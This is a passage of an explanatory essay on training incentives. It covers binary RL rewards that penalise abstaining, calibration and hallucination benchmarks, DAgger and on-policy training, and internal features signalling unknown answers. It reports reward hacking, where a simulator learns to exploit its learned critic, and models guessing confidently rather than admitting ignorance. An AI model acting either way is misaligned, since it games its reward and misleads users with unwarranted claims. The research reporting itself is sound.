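A benchmark affects a model through the developers who read the score, but a reward in reinforcement learning changes the model directly. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), almost all successful uses of reinforcement learning to teach step-by-step reasoning had based the reward only on whether the answer was right.

Suppose a model tries one training question eight times. It replies "I don't know" three times, gives four wrong answers and makes one lucky guess. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other reply earns 0, the average reward is 1/8. Common training methods adjust each reply's probability in proportion to the difference between its reward and the average. That difference is +0.875 for the lucky guess and −0.125 for each of the other seven replies, so training discourages each "I don't know" as much as each wrong answer.

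If none of the eight attempts succeeds, every reply gets the average reward of zero and the model doesn't change. The pressure against abstaining comes from questions on which guesses sometimes succeed. Many of these are multiple-choice questions, and very few are about strangers' birthdays. A model reluctant to abstain about birthdays would have to have learned that reluctance elsewhere, much as Schulman suggested for fine-tuning.

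The same reward can also make a model's answers too uniform. Suppose the model's information supports three answers with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. Under the logarithmic loss, the best a model can do is give the answers those same probabilities. Under a right-or-wrong reward, sampling answers in those proportions succeeds

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34%

of the time, while always giving the likeliest answer succeeds 40% of the time. Training thus favors the model that always gives the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence as the share of 50 answers that agreed, and by that measure this model would be 100% confident in an answer with a 40% chance of being right.

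This applies to questions whose answers the model can't learn from the reward. On the training questions, it may learn the right answers, and then its certainty is justified. Training does harm if it also makes the model certain about new questions whose answers it doesn't know.

### Calibration before and after

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plots the model's confidence in the options of multiple-choice exam questions against how often those options were right. Before post-training, the points lie close to the line of perfect calibration, and afterward they lie much further from it. This comparison is more useful than most because it tests the same model before and after post-training. But GPT-4's post-training relied on a reward learned from human preferences, which differs from a reward for correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues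 later found the same contrast in several model families between base models and models trained with preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's April 2025 results for its o3 reasoning model are also often cited. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, while the older o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, and so more right and wrong ones, but that it did not know why. If each correct answer earned one point and each hallucination lost one, o3 would have scored 26 per 100 questions and o1 would have scored 31. Both models had gone through extensive reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows that guessing increased from o1 to o3, but not that reinforcement learning caused the increase.

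More controlled studies reach similar conclusions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, and proposes a reward that takes confidence into account. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 warning by Song and colleagues that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined Llama 3.1 8B before and after training with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method. After training, the model gave its own responses higher probabilities, and the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong responses shrank, which makes wrong answers harder to identify by their probability. The paper treats the smaller gap as a sign of miscalibration, although it is a different fault from poor calibration.

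### Overconfidence from the training method

The training algorithm can cause part of the damage even when the reward is sound. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of events that could go either way. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule, so accurate probabilities should have earned the most on average.

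The first experiment used a minimal model and 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. The model could report any whole percentage from 1 to 99 as the probability of "yes". After training with GRPO, it reported 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below. Two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced accurate probabilities.

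Then they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a large gene-editing experiment. The model had to predict whether disrupting a given gene would strongly affect a given feature of the cell.

| Training method | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without normalization | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, so a developer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

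The cause is one step in GRPO. The algorithm has the model answer the same prompt several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. That division is the normalization. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model reports 70% in one attempt and 90% in another. If the event happens, the 90% report earns 0.25 more than the 70% report. If it doesn't, the 90% report earns 1.10 less. On average the bolder report does worse:

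0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15

Division by the standard deviation makes the gap between two attempts the same size in both cases. If that size is 1, the average becomes

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

and training now favors the bolder report. In larger groups the distortion is less extreme, but it works in the same direction. As the model's reports move above 50%, the rewards spread out more when the event fails to happen than when it happens, so the division weakens the penalty for overconfidence. That makes the reports bolder still, and the distortion grows.

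Dividing by the standard deviation in the same way plausibly strengthens the effect of lucky guesses under right-or-wrong rewards, though Bereket and Leskovec did not test this. In the example with eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the one right guess gets +2.6 instead of +0.875. On an easy question where seven of the eight attempts are right, each right answer gets only about +0.4.

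Removing the normalization fixed the calibration in both experiments, so neither reinforcement learning in general nor GRPO without that step inevitably produces overconfidence. But the tasks had explicit probabilities as answers, and the reward already favored honesty. The fix would not remove the incentive to guess when only right answers are rewarded.

### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, which defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. In October 2026 the firm introduced version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

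GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59% on the new version and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol has 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) gives 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort settings and Google's at high effort.

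The rate doesn't show how many questions a model got right. Argon's rate is 4%, but its accuracy is only 48%. The table combines the firm's accuracy figures, hallucination rates and net scores to estimate how four models would compare under different penalties. The official net score uses a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score, penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
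| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.5% | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.1 ranks first if errors carry no penalty, Carbon at penalties of 1 and 3, and Argon at 9. The models weren't told about the higher penalties, and the SimpleQA study suggests they would have abstained somewhat more if they had been.

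Models trained with modern methods can have low guessing rates, and those rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on the older version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. OpenAI lists reinforcement learning among the methods used to train GPT-6 Astra. Google accepted a small loss of accuracy with Argon, which answered 50% of the older questions correctly, 5 percentage points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

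The incentive on at least one major leaderboard has also changed since Kalai and colleagues did their survey. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its overall index, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. If the index adds the weighted percentages, answering a few more questions would raise the total only if each answer had more than a two-thirds chance of being right, whereas any chance above zero would be enough if only accuracy counted.

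These rates come from finished products, so we can't tell from them which stage of training is responsible. OpenAI's drop from 92% to 51% could come from a new reward, more examples of abstention, better knowledge or all of these.

A wrong answer can also come from a false belief rather than a guess. A model might give a date it considers 10% likely, or a false date it has learned and is 95% sure of, and both count equally as errors. A reward that penalized errors would discourage the 10% guess but do little to change the false belief, because the model would still expect to be right.

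The choice of questions also affects the rate. Argon's rate was 15% on the older version of the test and 4% on the newer one, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. Readers can therefore infer little about a model from a change in its rate between versions.

### Long conversations and web search

Short questions with one right answer, like those in SimpleQA, are a narrow test, and web search makes many of them easy. GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be harder. It has 950 conversations on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model reads each reply and writes a natural follow-up question, so the tested model has to build on what it has already written.

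Outside programming, an automatic judge splits the replies into separate claims and checks the citation that the model had to give for each one. The judge searches the web, reads full documents where needed, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a reply cited a real paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. In programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions.

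Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search also had a rate of about 30%. If missing knowledge were the only cause, search should have removed nearly all the errors. Many of the remaining errors were claims that went beyond the source. Letting a model reason before answering reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning effort didn't always reduce them further.

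These percentages can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience because HalluHard divides by the number of claims that the judge could check, so a model that makes few claims can have the same rate as one that makes many. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether the source was real and about 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other about 93% of the time on each question.

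Hallucinations became more common in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to errors that spread, as when a model builds on a false statement from its first reply. That would be compounding error across a conversation. The follow-up questions may also ask for more obscure details than the opening ones, which would raise the rate even if the earlier replies were correct. Correcting the earlier replies and then asking the same follow-up questions would separate the two explanations.

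## Does training on a model's own attempts make it less brittle?

Expert recordings contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them gets little practice at recovering from its own. On-policy training instead uses the situations the model reaches or the text it writes. The training signal can be an expert's correction, a stronger model's probabilities or a reward.

### DAgger

The standard method of this kind is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, by Ross and colleagues. It runs as a loop:

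1. Record the expert doing the task and train a clone on the recordings.
2. Let the clone do the task and save every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new clone on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the version that does best in a validation test.

The expert's answers become training data but don't affect the run in progress, so a clone heading for the ditch goes into it. In the early rounds, though, the expert can take control for a random share of the steps, because the first clones make so many mistakes that they would otherwise fill the dataset with situations that a better clone never reaches.

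The proof that this works compares the clones with the best single model in hindsight. Suppose that after many rounds, one fixed model could have matched the expert with an average error of 2% on the data from all rounds. A learner that retrains on everything so far can't do much worse than that model, averaged over the rounds, so the clones' average error is at most about 2%. Each clone's error is measured only in the situations it produced, so at least one clone must have an error rate of about 2% or less there.

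This is the error rate ε that the bound uHε needs, where H is the number of steps and u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the expert then takes over. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, one of the clones does worse than the expert by at most uHε plus a constant. For plain cloning, the guarantee is only H²ε, which is quadratic in the number of steps. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss function, which some linear models have and deep networks don't. The bound is also uninformative if no single model can imitate the expert in both the expert's situations and the clones' own.

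In a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, a simple linear model learned to steer from recordings of a person's driving. More recordings did not reduce its falls per lap, because the laps were all much alike and included no recoveries. With DAgger, which also trains on the model's own laps, the model almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the clone had no data for when Mario stood right against one, and it often got stuck there. Clones trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but they learned to get out from the expert's labels for those moments. They covered about 3,000 of the 4,200 to 4,300 units in an average stage.

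The gain was smaller in a task where errors matter less. When a model read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### When going back to the expert helps

Foster and colleagues call u the recoverability parameter. It measures how much harm one mistake does if the expert takes over afterward. A wrong turn in a grid of streets has a small u because a good driver soon gets back on the route, while driving off a cliff has a u as large as the number of steps left in the run. Interaction with the expert seemed valuable mainly when u is small, but they found that ordinary cloning can do just as well in theory if it uses the logarithmic loss.

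Let n be the number of demonstrations and N the number of candidate models, and let each step be worth up to one point. Leaving out constants, these are the limits on how many points the learner loses, for an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation:

| Method | Limit on points lost |
|---|---|
| Cloning that counts wrong actions | H² ln N / n |
| DAgger | u H ln N / n |
| Cloning with the logarithmic loss and shared parameters | H ln N / n |

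DAgger's limit is better than the previous limit only if u is well below 1. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on H/n for every class of models, even if the method can question the expert during training and every mistake is easy to repair.

Suppose each run has a 1 in n chance of an icy road, and the learner can't work out from dry roads how the expert drives on ice. There is about a 37% chance that n recordings include no ice. The chance is the same if the learner drives n runs itself while the expert labels every step. If it never meets ice in training, it may later do the wrong thing at each of the H steps of an icy run, even though each mistake loses only one point.

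The result assumes that the class of models includes the expert. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, and they construct cases where it does:

- The expert does something very complicated that the learner doesn't need to copy. In a two-step task, the first step may be almost impossible to imitate while the second can repair any first step. Cloning has to learn the complicated part, but DAgger can learn the repair from a handful of runs.
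- The expert reports how much each action would cost, not just which one they would take. This helps only when the learner chooses the situations.
- A situation that the expert never visits would reveal how the expert behaves everywhere else. A learner that deliberately went there would learn very quickly. DAgger wouldn't, because it only goes where its current clone happens to lead.
- The model uses separate parameters for each step, which is rare in practice.

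The video game results don't contradict the theorem. The kart model was linear and took a tiny image as input, so it probably couldn't represent a human driver's behavior, and it was trained on squared error instead of the logarithmic loss. Cloning loses its guarantee under those conditions. Most real systems are also too simple to match their expert exactly, so the theorem is a weak reason to give up interaction.

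### Corrections from a teacher model

Human experts are too slow to label every word of a chatbot's output, so on-policy distillation replaces them with a stronger language model, called the teacher. The student model writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probabilities it would have given to the next token at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Ordinary distillation does the same on text that the teacher wrote, so the student is never trained on what the teacher would do after one of the student's own mistakes.

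Many versions also reverse the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so that it averages over the student's choices instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives the right sign in an equation a probability of 99.9% and the wrong sign 0.1%, while the student gives them 90% and 10%. Averaged over the teacher's choices, the divergence is 0.10. Averaged over the student's, it is 0.37, because the student gives 10% to a token that the teacher almost rules out. The reversed form therefore puts more pressure on the student to stop choosing such tokens. However, the student still learns the teacher's errors and the teacher's confidence in them.

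Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, tested a similar method that uses a list of correct answers as the teacher. Their model, with 0.6 billion parameters, finds the documents needed to answer complicated questions. At each step it reads the question and the passages it has already found, then picks another passage. In normal training, those earlier passages are always correct. When the model was used on questions that needed four passages, the earlier passages included a wrong one 70% of the time at the third step and 89% at the fourth. The model found a passage it still needed 67% of the time when the earlier passages were all correct, and 28% of the time when they included a wrong one.

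Hard questions could explain part of that difference, since they cause both early and late mistakes. To check, the researchers deleted the wrong passages from a set of contaminated histories and ran the model again. Its success rate rose from 20.8% to 32.1%, which means the wrong passages themselves had lowered it.

They then changed only the training histories. In every pass through the data, the current model searched for answers to the training questions, and its histories replaced half of the correct ones. The target was always the earliest correct passage still missing, so no extra annotation was needed. The retrained model found complete sets of passages more often than the same model with normal training. The two models did about equally well when the history contained no mistakes, but the retrained model recovered far more often after one or more mistakes, as Ross and Bagnell's argument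 implies.

### Rewards in place of corrections

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt, not an expert. Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, used it on a model that simulates a stock market. The model had learned to predict the next message by training on about 48 billion tokens of real messages to an exchange, such as orders and cancellations for Google's stock. When it ran freely, its simulated market drifted away from realistic behavior.

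The researchers had the model generate 500 messages at a time and ran them through the exchange's matching rules. A second network, the critic, learned to distinguish the results from real trading, and its score served as the reward. The researchers then tried small random changes to the model's weights and moved the weights toward the changes that scored best.

Training the simulator on its own output shrank the average gap between real and simulated market statistics by 17.6% on 28 later trading days. Using the same computing power for more next-message training made no difference. The simulator's error grew 2.3-fold over 500 messages, down from 3.1-fold before, so it still compounded, but more slowly. The test used the same stock in a period that resembled the training years, so it is weak evidence of how the simulator would perform in a crash or a different market.

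In simulated experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Poyarkov and colleagues, robot arms trained by reinforcement learning coped much better with changed positions than arms trained by imitation.

A robot's own attempts can also help when the demonstrators were bad at the task. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used recordings from several simulated demonstrators of unknown skill, including groups whose members each acted correctly only 5% to 15% of the time. Their program estimates how good each recorded action was and uses the estimates as a reward. It then lets the robot act and refines the estimates with the new data. They report that it does about as well as methods given only the good actions.

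### Does fine-tuning memorize while reinforcement learning generalizes?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) in language models. The study used Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In the card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. In the navigation task, it follows written directions through real street scenes.

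The researchers changed each task's rule for the test. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to answer with words such as "left". The prompt always stated the new rule. The researchers also changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

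Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and, in the rule tests, used the same amount of computation.

| Change in the test | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text only | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, text only | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
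| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The card rows show the share of puzzles solved, and the two rows on direction words show the share of single steps that were right. Fine-tuning lowered the model's starting score in every row, and reinforcement learning raised it. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be explained by lost navigation skill alone. The most likely explanation is that the model kept answering with compass directions.

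The model trained by reinforcement learning still failed 85% of the card puzzles with new values, so "generalizes" is too strong a word for some of these results. It had also trained with several tries per puzzle and feedback from a checking program after each one. With one try, the gain on new rules was about half a point, compared with six points with ten tries.

Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed some fine-tuning by imitation first. Without it, every run of the card game failed because the model rambled and the program couldn't find an answer to score. After too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning couldn't restore the performance lost on new rules.

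### Challenges to the claim

Later studies have mostly criticized the fine-tuning data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the experiments behind the claim were run under very different conditions, and that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked solutions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples.

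Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, first reproduced the failure on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They suspected that the models had learned to ignore the instructions because these were the same in every training example. They tested this with a fake version of Sokoban, in which the prompt called for numbers as answers (1 for up, 2 for down and so on) but the program accepted only the original words. The fine-tuned models did almost as well in the fake version as in normal Sokoban, which showed that they could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instruction to use numbers.

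The researchers fixed this by replacing "up", "down", "left" and "right" with four random words, chosen anew for each training example, and stating in the prompt what each word meant. Success on new wordings rose markedly, and success in the fake version collapsed, as it should for a model that uses its instructions. The fine-tuned robots that carried out their usual task whatever the instruction said had the same fault, plausibly for the same reason.

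Varied prompts didn't help with harder puzzles, such as a larger Sokoban grid. For those, the models needed examples with worked reasoning. Models trained with both varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines. The researchers took the worked reasoning from a model they had already trained on each task by reinforcement learning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning had been given the same amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning, from science questions to planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem gave a lower average, although the two methods did about equally well on mathematics.

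Reinforcement learning, however, had used eight attempts per problem. When Hou and colleagues gave fine-tuning as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, it performed nearly as well. When they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, to match the total number of attempts, it performed equally well. They suggest that the wrong attempts contain useful correct steps. Larger datasets also contained more of the rare solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on the other tests.

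With one solution per problem, training on solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, gave worse results outside mathematics than training on solutions from the model's own reinforcement-learned version. The best large mixture, with 90% of its solutions from the reinforcement-learned version and 10% from Qwen3-14B, beat reinforcement learning.

These results weaken the claim that imitation itself leads to memorizing, which fits the evidence from robots, where the breadth of the data explained more than the training method did. They don't show that developers can do without reinforcement learning, because in both studies the best fine-tuning data came largely from a model trained with it. Chu's reinforcement learning runs also used fixed instructions, but those models didn't learn to ignore them, whereas fine-tuned models needed varied prompts to avoid doing so.

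Some of the gaps may be due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, the base model in Hou and colleagues' study scored 9.2%, the model trained with reinforcement learning 45.7%, and the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the 1.1% suggests that the scoring program often couldn't read the fine-tuned model's answers, whether or not the model also lost knowledge.

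### Why on-policy training forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) found that models trained on a new task with reinforcement learning also forgot less of what they could already do than models trained with fine-tuning, and their output probabilities moved less from where they started. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, for example, models still followed the new instructions early in fine-tuning but lost this ability as training went on.

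The explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already gives now and then. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 20% of the time and by method B 1% of the time, and fails otherwise. If the written example uses method B, fine-tuning pushes the model toward B. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own attempts, finds A far more often, and strengthens A. Both models end up solving the problem, but they have moved by different amounts. The divergence from the original model is

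ln(1/0.2) = 1.6 for a model that always uses A

ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 for a model that always uses B

Many reinforcement learning objectives also limit the movement directly by penalizing departures from the starting model, much like the self-distillation that protected known facts during fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues found that keeping fine-tuned models close to the original helped the models follow new instructions, though less than varied prompts did. It also slightly hurt performance on harder puzzles.

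Training on its own attempts also limits what a model can learn. If the model never tries a method, rewards can't teach it that method, but a written example can. Even a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe several hybrid methods that start the model partway through a recorded solution and let it finish, so that it succeeds often enough to learn.

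### Near the data and far from it

Training a model on its own output could teach it to handle the consequences of its own small errors. It could also prepare the model for conditions unlike anything in its data, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, give a theoretical reason for the difference. In their setting, a world model predicts the cost of each candidate plan, and a planner carries out the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose there are three plans:

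| Plan | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 9 |

The model is exactly right about A and B, which resemble its training data, and badly wrong about C, which doesn't. The planner picks C, so the true cost is 9 instead of 2. You and colleagues call such a mistake a hole. They prove that the planner's loss is at most twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost over all the candidate plans, which gives a limit of 16 in this example. The average error on recorded data gives no such limit, because the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and a hole can seem better than any plan the model predicts correctly.

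Developers often train a world model to continue from its own predictions and compare the result with a recording, which reduces exposure bias. You et al. argue that this doesn't change the planner's success. The recordings contain plans like A and B but not C, so the model gets better at following A and B without improving on C. In their simulations, copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point varied by 14 points in success, and the usual one-step prediction error didn't show which copies were better.

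Their proof shows only that accuracy near the data doesn't guarantee good plans. It doesn't show that training a model on its own predictions never improves them. The argument also doesn't apply to DAgger or to reinforcement learning in a live environment. A robot that carries out plan C finds out that its cost is 9, and the next round of training can correct the error. You et al. recommend using data from such off-track actions, or penalizing plans that leave the familiar region.

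A model's own attempts cover only the conditions it practices in. In Poyarkov and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning did far better than imitation under changes to positions and movement, which the model had explored in its attempts, but hardly better under visual changes, which it hadn't. Chu and colleagues' result for new cities looks like an exception, because their model, Llama, practiced only in New York. But Llama had presumably seen pictures of many cities before, so reinforcement learning may have taught it the task without damaging its ability to interpret images.

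### Noise and broader demonstrations

Recordings can give a model examples of recovery without any interaction. In noise injection, a computer disturbs the expert's actions during recording. For example, while a driver steers straight, the computer turns the wheel two degrees to the left, and the driver corrects. The recording always uses the driver's intended action as the label, so the model learns the correction and not the disturbance. Zhang and colleagues used this method on their simulated running robot, and Pomerleau's shifted camera images provided similar examples without disturbing the driver.

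Noise added during recording helps to the extent that it resembles the mistakes a clone will make, but those mistakes are often systematic, while random noise tends to cancel out. If random disturbances push a car half a centimeter left or right at each step, the car will typically be about 5 centimeters off after 100 steps, even if the driver never corrects it. A clone that always errs half a centimeter to the left will be 50 centimeters off, outside the area the noisy recordings cover.

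Qiu and colleagues trained a model on correct histories with wrong passages inserted, matching the number of mistakes the model itself made. This gave about half of the gain from training on the model's own histories. Using the model's own mistakes but collecting them only once, at the beginning, gave little more. The rest of the gain came from collecting them again in every pass, because the mistakes changed as the model learned.

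Broader demonstrations can cover conditions that a model doesn't meet in its own practice. Training on Fei and colleagues' recordings from many camera positions made a robot arm far more robust to a moved camera, which practice in a single setting wouldn't prepare it for. Wider data and the model's own attempts therefore solve different problems, and a developer who knows which conditions will change can record demonstrations under those conditions in advance.

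### Costs and risks

DAgger needs an expert that is available throughout training. A program, such as the Mario planner, can choose an action instantly. A human expert has to say what they would do while watching a car that doesn't respond to them, which is slow and probably less accurate than driving. Practice on real machines also causes crashes, so much of the robot evidence comes from simulators.

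Reinforcement learning uses more computation in place of an expert. The trading simulator's extra training took 12 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 170 hours for its original training, but it used only about a thousandth as many tokens, so each token took far more computing time.

The larger risk is that the model learns to satisfy the reward instead of doing the task. In Bismuth and colleagues' experiment, the market became more realistic for about 15 to 20 updates, then less realistic as the model learned to exploit the critic. The researchers therefore chose among saved versions using a separate benchmark that didn't involve the critic. Any developer who trains on a learned reward needs such a check, because the reward will keep improving even as the model gets worse at the task.

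Training a model on its own attempts doesn't make its confidence accurate. The model can recover well from its mistakes and still give no sign of which answers are wrong. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards can make calibration worse.

### The case for learning from experience

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make the broadest case for on-policy training in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that progress from imitating human data is slowing as the best of that data runs out, and that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They think future agents should learn mostly from their own long-running interaction with the world, with rewards based on measurable results instead of human judgments of their answers. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from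 human proofs and then from far more that it generated itself.

Experiments partly support the idea that training on a model's own attempts makes it less brittle. Robots, retrievers and market simulators all improved by training on situations they had produced, and in the market simulator more imitation of the same kind of data didn't help. But Hou and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to imitate another model's attempts did as well as one that learned from its own. The benefit may therefore come more from the data that attempts produce than from the way a model is trained on them.

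AlphaProof also had the advantage that a computer can check a proof with certainty, which is possible for few other tasks. The market simulator had only a learned critic, which it soon began to exploit. Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning over months or years of use, but the experiments here all stopped after a fixed period of training.

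## Can a model be trained to say how sure it is?

A model can learn to recover from mistakes by practicing on its own attempts, but its confidence becomes more accurate only if the training signal depends on that confidence. Several research groups have designed example answers and rewards that provide this signal. Most of this work assumes that a language model already has some information about whether it knows an answer, and that training mainly has to connect this information to what the model writes.

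### Signs of not knowing inside the model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chatbot model, when someone asks it about a person. By default, internal features that represent "can't answer" are active and lead the model to write that it has too little information. If the question names someone famous, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names become active and suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers. These stay active when the question is about "Michael Batkin", a name the model doesn't recognize, and it declines. The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model then quite consistently wrote that he plays chess.

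The circuit can also fail by itself. A model may recognize a name without having learned anything else about the person, and the familiar name can still switch off the refusal. In one case, Claude gave a wrong answer when asked for a paper by a researcher whose name it recognized.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features for athletes and movies using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into separate features. By changing these features, they could make a chat model refuse questions about well-known subjects or make up facts about unknown ones. They found the features in the base model, so chat training apparently reused a mechanism that next-word training had already produced.

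A sign that an input is unfamiliar to a model doesn't show that the model's answer is wrong, though. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched all 32,768 features of one small model and found a feature that produces the opening word of a refusal, but none that marks wrong answers. The features strongest on wrong answers related to topic and phrasing.

Researchers often use the AUROC to measure how well a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the confidence a model stated in words scored only 0.564. Three other signals scored about 0.85: the probability of the answer's tokens, the probability the model gave to its answer being true, and a probe,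 a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state. After a follow-up message designed to persuade the model, the stated confidence improved to 0.729 and the token probability fell to 0.630. The probe became worse at predicting whether the answer was true and better at predicting whether the model would stick to it, so internal signals reflect more than what the model knows.

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, so their numbers carry almost no information. Other models give informative numbers on the wrong scale. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence, which fell to between 0.005 and 0.032 after a correction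 fitted on separate questions. Like temperature scaling, that correction can't improve the ranking of answers, so it helps only models whose stated confidence already ranks them well.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that estimates a model's accuracy from its internal state, then adjusts that state until the model's stated confidence matches the estimate. This improved calibration four- to sevenfold without retraining, which supports the idea that much of the miscalibration comes from how models report the information they contain.

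### Teaching refusals by example

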